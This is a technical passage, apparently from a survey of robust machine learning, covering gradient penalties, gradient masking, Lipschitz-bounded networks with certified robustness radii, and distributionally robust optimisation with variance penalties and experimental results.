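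The other cause is that the penalty measures slopes only at the training examples, so a network can reduce them there without becoming any less steep nearby. Suppose a logistic classifier has an example at distance 1/6 from its decision boundary. With ε = 0.3, the adversary can push the example across. The table shows the effect of multiplying all coefficients by ten, which doesn't move the boundary.

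| ‖θ‖* | Margin | Loss | Loss plus gradient penalty | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 4.02 |

The larger coefficients score much better on the penalised objective but perform much worse under attack. The log-loss is nearly flat at a confidently correct prediction, so the gradient there is small even though the boundary is just as close. Misclassified examples counteract this, because their gradients grow with the coefficients. But a large network may classify almost all its training data correctly, leaving few misclassified examples to limit the size of its weights.

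Misleading gradients also affect the evaluation of defences. An attack that follows the gradient makes no progress from a flat spot, so a network may appear robust even though other points within the ball would fool it. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many proposed defences relied on such gradient masking until stronger attacks defeated them, which led to the development of AutoAttack. Finlay and Oberman attacked their networks without using gradients and found no sign of masking. The ImageNet results above come from AutoAttack, so masking is unlikely to explain them.

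Adversarial training with a single FGSM step can fail in a similar way, since it too relies on the gradient at the original image. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained this way and attacked at the same perturbation size classified 61.6 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, but 0.0 per cent at 8/255. Accuracy without an attack was still 84.9 per cent at 8/255. The network had learnt to resist the one perturbation that the linear approximation selects, but not others of the same size. Variants of the method, including one that starts the step from a random point near the image, kept accuracy under AutoAttack between 36 and 42 per cent at 8/255.

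Other remedies change what the penalty measures. Johnson and Rim list penalties on the curvature of the loss and on its departure from a straight line within the ball. Fonseca and Junca penalise the gradient at scenarios that the user chooses, which may include adverse events outside the sample. In a portfolio problem, adding scenarios from past crises improved the worst outcomes on new data. But a penalty at finitely many points does not measure the gradient between them, and a guarantee for a whole neighbourhood needs a bound on the gradient throughout it.

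## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant: from penalty to certificate

A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant limits its slope at every input, including the points between examples that a gradient penalty misses. In the linear models of the earlier sections, the constant was a norm of the coefficients. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly for a deep network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large network.

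### Bounding the constant layer by layer

The usual substitute for a network's exact Lipschitz constant is an upper bound computed from its layers. If one function stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 6. A linear layer stretches Euclidean distances by at most the spectral norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never stretches them. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

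The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, give the example of a two-layer network that computes the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which multiplies lengths by √2. The second adds the two hidden values and also has a spectral norm of √2. The product is 2, but the true constant is 1, because the two hidden units are never active together. If ten such networks are chained, the output is still |x| and the constant is still 1, but the product is 1,024.

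For ℓ∞ perturbations, Huster and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of ReLU layers does better. For a function of one variable, they add the sizes of all the changes in its slope to the absolute slopes at the two ends. In a ReLU network, this total is at most twice the product of the layer norms. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and the product must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns has a total of 20, so its product must be at least 10, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1, the same as for |x|. A penalty on the product therefore discourages functions that bend often, even if they are nowhere steep.

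*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* describes a method that sometimes lowers the product bound by a factor of up to 8. The bounds remained extremely large for image networks such as AlexNet, and the paper leaves open whether the true constants are large too. Huster and colleagues also examine a method that bounds two layers jointly. It gives exactly 1 for |x|, but it too can be arbitrarily loose for oscillating functions.

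### From a constant to a certified radius

A known bound L on the constant turns a prediction into a guarantee. A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance t, the vector of scores moves by at most Lt. The fastest way to close the gap between the top two scores is to lower one and raise the other equally, which closes it by √2 per unit of movement. The predicted class therefore cannot change within the radius

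(top score − second score) / (√2·L).

If both input and score distances are measured in ℓ∞, the factor √2 becomes 2, because both scores can then change by L times the input distance at once. A binary classifier that predicts the sign of a single score f(x) has the radius |f(x)|/L.

Suppose the scores are 3.1, 1.9 and 0.4, and L = 2. The gap between the top two scores is 1.2, so the certified radius is 1.2/(√2 · 2) = 0.42. If the true constant is 2 but the product of layer norms gives a bound of 20, the certified radius shrinks to 0.042, although the network is no less robust.

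The gap shows how robust a prediction is only if the network's Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks in *Lipschitz Thinking*. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2 at the image, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a gap of only 0.34 at the same image, but its certified radius was about 0.24.

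Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network, but it guarantees only that the prediction is stable. A confidently wrong prediction also has a certified radius. The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, note that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation, while accuracy under a known attack is an upper bound.

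### Three ways to control the constant

The first method is a soft penalty used in Parseval networks, which Brau and colleagues credit to Cisse and colleagues. It adds (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F² to the training loss for each weight matrix W. This term equals β/2 times the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ of W, so it pushes all of them towards 1. A matrix whose singular values all equal 1 preserves lengths, and a square matrix with this property is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone replaces σ by σ(3 − σ²)/2. Starting from 0.8, three steps give 0.944, 0.995 and 0.99997. During training, however, the gradient of the classification loss moves the singular values away from 1 again.

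The penalty alone therefore gives no certificate, because a certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the trained network. If the penalty leaves each of 30 layers with a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 4.3, and assuming a constant of 1 would give radii more than four times as large as the product supports. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to calculate a spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above and avoids this error.

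The user can also run a separate verifier, which bounds the outputs in a neighbourhood of one input. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports one for Euclidean perturbations. On networks trained with Lipschitz regularisation, it raised verified accuracy by 2 to 11.5 per cent over an earlier verifier, SDP-CROWN. It also certified networks trained without that regularisation, which are harder to certify with methods based on the Lipschitz constant.

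The second method builds the limit into each layer. Training adjusts a matrix θ of free parameters, and a fixed formula turns θ into a weight matrix with spectral norm at most 1. The Cayley transform, for example, takes the skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ and returns (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, A contains a single number a, and the result is a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan a. Every value of θ gives a layer with Lipschitz constant 1, so ordinary gradient descent cannot exceed the limit. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that the transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, no finite a gives a half turn. The main drawback is the extra computation, because each training step must evaluate the formula for every layer and differentiate through it.

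Constrained layers work better with an activation function other than ReLU. ReLU sets negative values to zero and so shrinks many vectors, which the later constrained layers cannot stretch again. Many constrained networks instead sort the hidden values in pairs, which changes only their order and so preserves length. Sorting also makes the product bound exact in the earlier example. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. The output is |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, and the product bound is also 1 because both layers have spectral norm 1.

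The third method starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes the part of each gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. The exponential is a rotation, so the product is still orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but the updates in large networks are small enough that a few terms of its power series suffice. The errors accumulate, so once per epoch the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

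This optimiser works on matrices, not directly on the convolutions that image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

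The proofs for all three methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from a certifier that had been formally proved correct in exact arithmetic. An adversary who controls the network's weights can produce such certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray gives a corrected method that accounts for rounding in the network. Programming errors can do more damage than rounding. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a flawed reference implementation certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

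### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading 2025 network whose layers are orthogonal by construction. The figures are from Hu and colleagues. "Generated images" means that training also used images from a diffusion model. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

| Data set | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
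|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
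| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small and measured in Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a radius of 36/255 allows one of them to change by 36 steps, or all of them to change by about two thirds of a step each. The certified accuracy of the largest CIFAR-10 model falls from 81.7 per cent at this radius to 55.8 per cent at three times the radius.

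Hu and colleagues report a 3 per cent gain on ImageNet at the smaller radius over the BRONet trained without generated images. Their gain over the BRONet trained with generated images is half a point, and their model is about 23 times as large. The improvement is clearer at radius 1, where the earlier network in their comparison, LiResNet with 51 million parameters, reached 14.2 per cent.

Larger models seem to help when there is enough data. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. But on CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the model size from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small data set.

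Accuracy under attack is harder to compare. Brau and colleagues report a best figure of 74 per cent for CIFAR-10, from adversarial training on 300 million generated images, but they give neither the norm nor the size of the perturbation. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained Swin Transformer of the previous section reached 56.1 per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255 per pixel. That attack may change every pixel, so its Euclidean length can be far greater than 36/255, but it can change any one value by at most 4 steps, whereas a perturbation of Euclidean length 36/255 can change a single value by 36. Neither set of perturbations therefore contains the other. Clean accuracy can be compared directly, and the gap between 77.2 per cent for the Swin Transformer and 57.0 for LipNeXt shows that a deterministic certificate on ImageNet still means giving up a great deal of accuracy.

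### Why attention is not Lipschitz

LipNeXt uses shifts partly because attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each vector in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens, after linear transformations. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so a change in one token has a larger effect when the others are large.

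Three one-dimensional tokens, s, R and −R, are enough to show the effect. Suppose all the linear transformations leave the tokens unchanged. At s = 0, all three tokens have equal weight in the first token's output, which is 0. If s increases slightly, weight shifts from −R towards R, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. That rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without bound as R increases, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

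If the tokens stay in a bounded region, the slope is bounded too. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses this to build transformers from attention layers that each take one step of gradient descent. Such a layer has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to the token it updates if its step size is in a permitted range. That range depends on the region containing the layer's inputs, so each layer needs its own range.

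Other designs change the formula for the attention weights. One replaces the product of two tokens with the negative squared distance between them. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalisation, whose slope grows without bound as the variance within a token approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stabilising training.

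### Do bounded networks lack expressive power?

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that methods based on the Lipschitz constant have limited expressive power. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its layer norms. A stronger penalty reduced clean accuracy and, beyond a certain point, no longer enlarged the certified region. Certificates were similarly weak on the training data, which suggests underfitting.

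The data allow much larger radii. Huster and colleagues prove that if examples of opposite classes are more than c apart, a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c can classify every example correctly, even under any perturbation shorter than c/2. They report that 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a radius of 2.29, about 16 times 36/255. The function in their proof interpolates between stored examples and would probably generalise poorly. They attribute the smaller radii certified in practice to the methods used to bound the constant, and call for networks that can represent every function of a given constant with a tight bound.

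Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) reply in *Pay attention to your loss* that, for classification, limiting the constant is no restriction. Dividing all of a network's scores by its constant L gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same decisions and so has the same accuracy. Its robustness is also unchanged, because robustness depends on the ratio of the gaps between scores to the constant, and both shrink by the same factor. The boundary between classes can be arbitrarily intricate, since the limit applies to the slope of the score and not to the shape of the boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

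Béthune and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of earlier bounded networks largely to the loss. If two examples of opposite classes are 0.5 apart, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can classify both correctly with margins of 0.25, but the log-loss of each is still 0.58, not far below the 0.69 of a coin toss. Training can then reduce the average loss further by enlarging the margins of easy examples while shrinking those of hard ones. If the loss first multiplies the margin by a factor τ of 32, the log-loss falls to 0.0003, so classifying both examples correctly nearly eliminates their loss. As τ goes to zero, training maximises the average margin, and they prove that the error rate of such a classifier can be arbitrarily close to one half, even if the classes do not overlap. With a tuned loss, a small convolutional network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on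 CIFAR-10.

Chiron and colleagues' results fit this account. Multiplying the scores by τ inside the loss has the same effect as raising the permitted constant, and they found that a network trained with constant 32 was much more accurate than one trained with constant 1. Multiplying the scores after training corrects overconfidence or underconfidence but doesn't change the decisions or the radii.

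The two positions are compatible because they concern different sets of functions. Huster and colleagues' theorem covers ReLU networks with a bounded product of layer norms, while Béthune and colleagues' reply covers all functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Sorting activations narrow the difference between the two sets. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that networks with these activations can approximate any real-valued function with a given Lipschitz constant, under suitable limits on the layer norms. They also cite proofs that ReLU networks can do so if they include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as multiclass classifiers.

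Béthune and colleagues concede that the limit does restrict regression, where the slope is part of the answer, so no function with constant 1 fits y = 2x. For classification, dividing an ordinary network by its constant preserves its accuracy but also its tiny certified radii. Larger radii require training for wide margins, which lost some accuracy in their experiments. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.0 to 41.0 per cent when Hu and colleagues trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255, with the same architecture and the same limit on the constant, so its low accuracy doesn't prove that its expressive power is limited.

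### From single inputs to distributions

A certificate applies to one input, whereas the penalties in the earlier sections bound an average over a distribution. If the adversary can move each input by at most ε (a type-∞ limit) and cannot change labels, the worst-case error rate on the test set is at most one minus the certified accuracy at ε.

A type-1 adversary can concentrate its budget on a few examples. Suppose that, of ten test examples, one is already misclassified, two have certified radii of 0.1 and 0.2, and the rest have radii of at least 0.5. At a radius of 0.03, the type-∞ error rate stays at 10 per cent. The type-1 adversary has a total budget of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, which may be enough to change the predictions for the two examples with small radii, so the certificates guarantee only an error rate of at most 30 per cent. Calculating this bound requires the radii of all the examples,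 not just the certified accuracy at a single radius.

Extending the type-∞ bound to new data is easier here than in the earlier sections because the network is fixed before the test. A certified accuracy of 80 per cent on 10,000 independent test images has a margin of error of about 0.8 points at 95 per cent confidence, whatever the dimension of the images. The result applies to new images from the same source after perturbations of up to ε. It does not cover images from a new camera that changes most of them by more than ε. Each new image's certificate still guarantees that perturbations within its certified radius will not change the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

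The size of the Lipschitz constant L matters again for the expected loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes, rises by at most √2 per unit of movement in the scores. By the Wasserstein argument from the section on logistic regression, its worst case over a type-1 ball is therefore at most the average loss plus √2·Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the added term is 0.14. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises this term to 1.4 but leaves every decision and certified radius unchanged. Béthune and colleagues' claim that only the ratio matters therefore holds for the error rate but not for the expected loss, which also depends on how confident the network is when it is wrong.

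## Variance penalties: reweighting the sample within a divergence ball

The adversaries in the previous four sections moved examples to new points. An adversary with a φ-divergence budget changes only the weights on the examples. The resulting penalty depends on how much the loss varies across the sample, not on how steep it is between examples.

### The identity for a χ² ball

Let ℓᵢ be the loss of example i, ℓ̄ the mean loss (the empirical risk) and s² the variance of the losses over the sample. The adversary gives example i the weight qᵢ = (1 + uᵢ)/N instead of 1/N, so uᵢ is the relative change in its weight. The changes average to zero because the weights still sum to 1, and none can be below −1 because weights cannot be negative. The χ² divergence is the mean of uᵢ², so a ball of radius r contains all weightings for which this mean is at most r.

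The expected loss under the new weights is

ℓ̄ + (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most √r·s. The adversary reaches this value with uᵢ = √r(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/s, which changes each weight in proportion to the example's distance from the mean loss. Hence

worst-case risk = ℓ̄ + √(r s²),

as long as none of these weights is negative. For losses 0, 1, 1 and 2, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.5. A radius of 0.08 gives the weights 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35 and a worst-case risk of 1.2.

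As r grows, the smallest loss is the first to reach zero weight, at r = s²/(ℓ̄ − smallest loss)², which is 0.5 in the example. At larger radii the formula gives negative weights, which the adversary cannot use, so the true worst case is lower.

| Radius r | Formula | True worst case | Worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
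| 2 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0, 0.07, 0.07, 0.86 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The formula is therefore an upper bound at every radius and is exact up to the limit. If the smallest loss is zero, the limit is (s/ℓ̄)², which is large when a few examples account for most of the loss. For a classifier that errs on 10 per cent of examples, with a loss of 1 per error and 0 otherwise, the formula is exact up to r = 9.

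Beyond the limit, the adversary drops every example whose loss is below some threshold and weights the rest in proportion to their excess over it. In the example, the threshold at r = 2 is 0.91. According to *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega, 2018), finding the weights by bisection takes on the order of N log N operations. Training then takes an ordinary gradient step with the new weights. To save time, their algorithm computes the weights on a random subset of the data. The gradient from a subset is biased, so the algorithm enlarges the subset geometrically until it covers the whole sample.

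The penalty √(r s²) is also a Hilbert norm, for a kernel that treats any two distinct examples as completely dissimilar.

### Other divergences and their scales

For any smooth φ, a small change in weight costs about φ″(1)uᵢ²/2, because the linear term averages zero. A ball of radius δ is then almost the same as a χ² ball of radius

r = 2δ/φ″(1),

and the worst-case risk is approximately ℓ̄ + √(r s²). Papers on the subject scale both the divergence and its radius differently, so the same symbol ρ can stand for different amounts of robustness. The table converts their conventions, with N for the sample size.

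| Source | Divergence | Radius as written | Value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* | KL | η | 2η |
| Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* | Smooth φ with φ″(1) = 2 | ρ/N | ρ/N |
| Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* | χ² with φ(s) = (s − 1)²/2 | ρ/N | 2ρ/N |
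| Ghosh and colleagues | χ² with φ(s) = (s − 1)² | ρ in the definition, ρ/N in the variance formula | ρ/N |

Lam also derives the next term for a KL ball. If κ₃ is the mean cubed deviation of the loss from its average,

worst-case risk = ℓ̄ + √(2η s²) + (η/3)(κ₃/s²) + smaller terms.

The additional term is positive when a few losses are much larger than the rest, which is the usual case in machine learning. The standard-deviation formula then underestimates the KL worst case. Suppose one example in ten has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At η = 0.01 the formula gives 0.142, and Lam's third term raises this to 0.145, which is correct to three decimals. At η = 0.5 the formula gives 0.40, but the true KL worst case is 0.495. The χ² worst case at the matching radius, r = 1, is exactly 0.40. The standard-deviation penalty is a safe bound for the χ² divergence but only a small-radius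 approximation for KL.

A KL adversary also reweights the sample differently, making each weight proportional to e^(βℓᵢ), where β grows with the radius, so no example gets zero weight. For the losses 0, 1, 1 and 2, it raises the weighted mean loss to 1.90 at η = 1, compared with 1.86 for the χ² adversary at r = 2.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong prove that the approximation holds uniformly over θ. If the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set and the loss does not change too fast with θ, the largest error over all θ vanishes faster than 1/√N when the radius is of order 1/N. An approximation at each θ separately would not justify comparing the minimisers of the two objectives, because the error might be large at the θ that minimises one of them.

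### Charging for divergence instead of limiting it

Gotoh and colleagues study an adversary who may choose any weights but pays for the divergence. In terms of a loss, the objective of Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, is the largest value of the reweighted loss minus D(Q, P̂)/δ. For small δ it equals

ℓ̄ + δs²/(2φ″(1)),

up to terms that vanish faster than δ. The penalty is now the variance, where a ball gives the standard deviation. The adversary's best response has a mean squared weight change of δ²s²/φ″(1)², so a fixed price corresponds to a larger ball for a model with more variable losses. With φ(s) = (s − 1)² and δ = 0.8, the losses 0, 1, 1 and 2 receive the same weights as in the ball of radius 0.08. Halving the spread of the losses would leave the price unchanged but cut the radius to 0.02.

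Their main result is that, on new data, a small amount of robustness reduces the variance of the outcome much more than it changes the mean. The mean loss is flat at the ordinary solution, so a small step away changes it only to second order. The variance usually has a nonzero slope there, so it changes to first order.

Two examples illustrate the result, with performance estimated by the bootstrap. In a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer cases, δ = 0.2 improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1 per cent and lowered its variance by about 33 per cent. Doubling δ eliminated the gain in the mean but lowered the variance by almost 40 per cent. In a portfolio problem with ten assets and only 50 monthly returns, every positive δ reduced expected utility, so cross-validation on the mean would give δ = 0. But δ = 3 cut the variance by 42 per cent while reducing expected utility by 0.07 per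 cent. Gotoh and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the mean against the variance and choosing δ from the curve. They found that the customary confidence levels of 90 to 99 per cent led to very conservative portfolios.

### Confidence bounds without the true distribution in the ball

A φ-divergence ball around the sample cannot contain a continuous P, but it still gives a confidence bound, because its worst case reproduces a familiar statistical formula. With r = 2.71/N, the worst-case risk is approximately

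ℓ̄ + 1.645·s/√N,

the textbook one-sided 95 per cent limit for a mean. For 1,000 examples with mean loss 0.30 and standard deviation 0.40, this is 0.321.

Duchi and colleagues extend the argument from one fixed model to the optimum. If a single θ minimises the true risk, the smallest worst-case risk exceeds the smallest true risk with a probability that approaches 95 per cent. The radius needs no adjustment for the dimension of the data, and the losses need only a finite variance plus the smoothness in θ mentioned above. But the bound applies to the smallest true risk, and the fitted model's true risk is higher. To bound the true risk of all models at once, Duchi and Namkoong need ρ to grow at least in proportion to d log N for a linear model with d parameters.

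Both results assume independent examples. In a time series whose neighbouring losses are positively correlated, the standard deviation of the average loss is larger than s/√N. If the correlation is 0.5 between successive losses and halves with each further step, the variance of the average is about three times what it would be for independent losses. By Duchi and colleagues' formula, a nominal two-sided 95 per cent interval then covers the true value only about 74 per cent of the time. They correct for this by splitting the series into blocks and measuring how much the bound varies between them.

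Lam also considers simulations that draw from the same input distribution at every step, as when a model of a queue draws one service time per customer. Any error in that distribution is repeated at every step. For a total cost that adds up T independent draws with standard deviation σ, Lam's expansion gives a worst-case increase of √(2η)·Tσ, although the standard deviation of the total is only √T·σ. With T = 100, σ = 1 and η = 0.005, the increase is 10, whereas the single-period formula applied to the total cost gives 1. The single-period formula gives a smaller increase because it treats η as the limit on the KL divergence for the whole sequence, but the divergences of the separate steps add up to Tη. In a Markov decision process, the corresponding penalty involves the variance of the next state's value.

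### A convex substitute for the variance penalty

Statistical theory offers a reason to penalise the standard deviation even without an adversary. For many model classes, a bound of the form

true risk ≤ ℓ̄ + C√(s²/N) + C′/N

holds with high probability for all θ at once. A model that makes the right-hand side small is therefore safer than one that only makes ℓ̄ small. Maurer and Pontil proposed minimising such an expression directly, but it is generally not convex in θ, even when the loss is, so a descent method can stop at a poor local minimum.

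Duchi and Namkoong illustrate the difficulty with the loss |θ − x| and data at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The variance of the loss is 0.56 at θ = 0, falls to 0.50 at θ = 0.25 and θ = −0.25, and rises to 2 at θ = 2, beyond which it is constant. It has two minima with a hump between them, so it is not convex. The worst-case risk over a ball is convex whenever the losses are, because a weighted average of convex losses is convex for any fixed weights, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

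The two objectives agree until a weight reaches zero, and only beyond that point can they differ so much. Suppose model A has losses 0 and 1 on two examples and model B has losses 1 and 1, so A is at least as good on both. The penalised risk is 0.5 + 0.5√r for A and 1 for B, so B has the lower penalised risk when r is above 1. At r = 4 the value for A is 1.5, which corresponds to weights of −0.5 and 1.5. Because the first weight is negative, raising the loss on the first example lowers the penalised risk. The robust objective allows no negative weights, so its value for A never exceeds 1, which is its value for B. In general, it never gives a lower value to a model whose loss is higher on every example.

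For losses within a range of length M, the two objectives agree whenever s² is at least rM². Otherwise the penalty √r·s is less than rM, so the formula never overstates the worst-case risk by more than rM. If σ² is the true variance of the loss, about 44ρM²/σ² examples are enough for exact agreement with high probability. (Duchi and Namkoong's theorem omits ρ from this condition, but the proof requires it.) The objectives therefore disagree only for models with nearly constant losses, for which both penalties are small.

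### Faster rates and their price

Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with high probability, the true risk of the robust model is at most

min over θ of { true risk + 2√(r × true variance of the loss) } + a term of order ρ/N.

If some good model's loss has almost no variance, the excess risk of variance-penalised training can shrink nearly like 1/N, whereas ordinary training may only achieve 1/√N. This happens in the following problem. The data take the values −1, 0 and 1, and 0 has probability 1/√N. The loss is |θ − x| − |x|, and the best θ is 0, where the loss is zero for every x.

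Moving θ from 0 towards 1 lowers the loss for observations at 1 and raises it for all others, so the move reduces the average loss only if observations at 1 have more than half of the total weight. With N = 10,000, the values 1 and −1 each have probability 0.495, and the share of each in the sample has a standard deviation of 0.005. Ordinary training moves θ to 1 or −1 if either share exceeds 0.5, which happens in about 32 per cent of samples and raises the expected loss by 0.01. The adversary takes weight away from the observations whose loss the move lowers. At r = 0.0004 it can reduce their share by 0.01, so the robust solution stays at 0 unless one share exceeds 0.51, which happens in about 0.3 per cent of samples.

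The proved bound of 45 log N/N is much weaker than this direct calculation, since it falls below 1/√N only for N above about 330,000. Duchi and Namkoong call the example contrived. Subtracting |x| from the loss makes the variance vanish at the optimum. Their simulation similarly uses a loss that is constant at the best parameters. In one setting with 100 observations, the robust method's average excess risk was 0.0076, compared with 0.042 for ordinary training.

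In ordinary problems, the robust estimate is biased towards parameters with less variable losses. The bias depends on how fast the standard deviation of the loss changes near the best θ. For linear regression with normal errors and a correct model, that rate is zero, so the estimator is as efficient as least squares in large samples. The penalty also does not depend on the units of the features, so recording one in centimetres instead of metres rescales its coefficient but leaves the predictions unchanged. This is not true of ridge regression or the Lasso.

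### Experiments with rare classes

In their first experiment on real data, Duchi and Namkoong predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme will cut a protein fragment. Of 6,590 fragments, 1,360 were cut. They trained an ℓ1-constrained logistic regression on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the average test results, with ρ converted to r.

| Radius r | Log-loss | Error rate | Error rate, cut | Error rate, not cut |
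|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| 0.034 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| 0.34 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| 3.4 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

The gain is almost entirely on the rare class, whose examples have higher losses and so receive more weight. At r = 3.4 the adversary can put all the weight on 23 per cent of the sample. If the class balance shifted so that the enzyme cut half of all new fragments, and the error rate within each class stayed the same, the overall error would be 11.0 per cent with ordinary training and 9.0 per cent with training at the largest radius.

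Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why the error rate fell while the log-loss rose. One possible reason is that the adversary takes weight from easy examples. Training then puts less emphasis on making the losses on those examples very small, but the model can still classify them correctly.

In the second experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained a classifier on a tenth of about 800,000 Reuters news articles and tested it on the rest. The articles fall into four categories, which may overlap. Economics is the rarest, with 15 per cent of the articles. Recall is the share of a category's articles that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the articles it puts in a category that belong there.

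| Radius r | Precision, Economics | Recall, Economics | Precision, all | Recall, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.6% | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.025 | 87.8% | 70.4% | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.25 | 87.6% | 72.4% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| 2.5 | 86.6% | 76.8% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| 25 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 91.2% | 93.1% |

As r increased to 2.5, recall for Economics rose by 9 points and precision fell by 2.4. At r = 25 recall rose further, but not enough to make up for the loss of precision. The improvements are substantial, but neither experiment compared the method with the obvious alternative of manually giving the rare class a higher weight. The useful radii were also far larger than sampling error would justify. With 80,000 training articles, the radius for a 95 per cent confidence bound on the optimal risk is about 0.00003.

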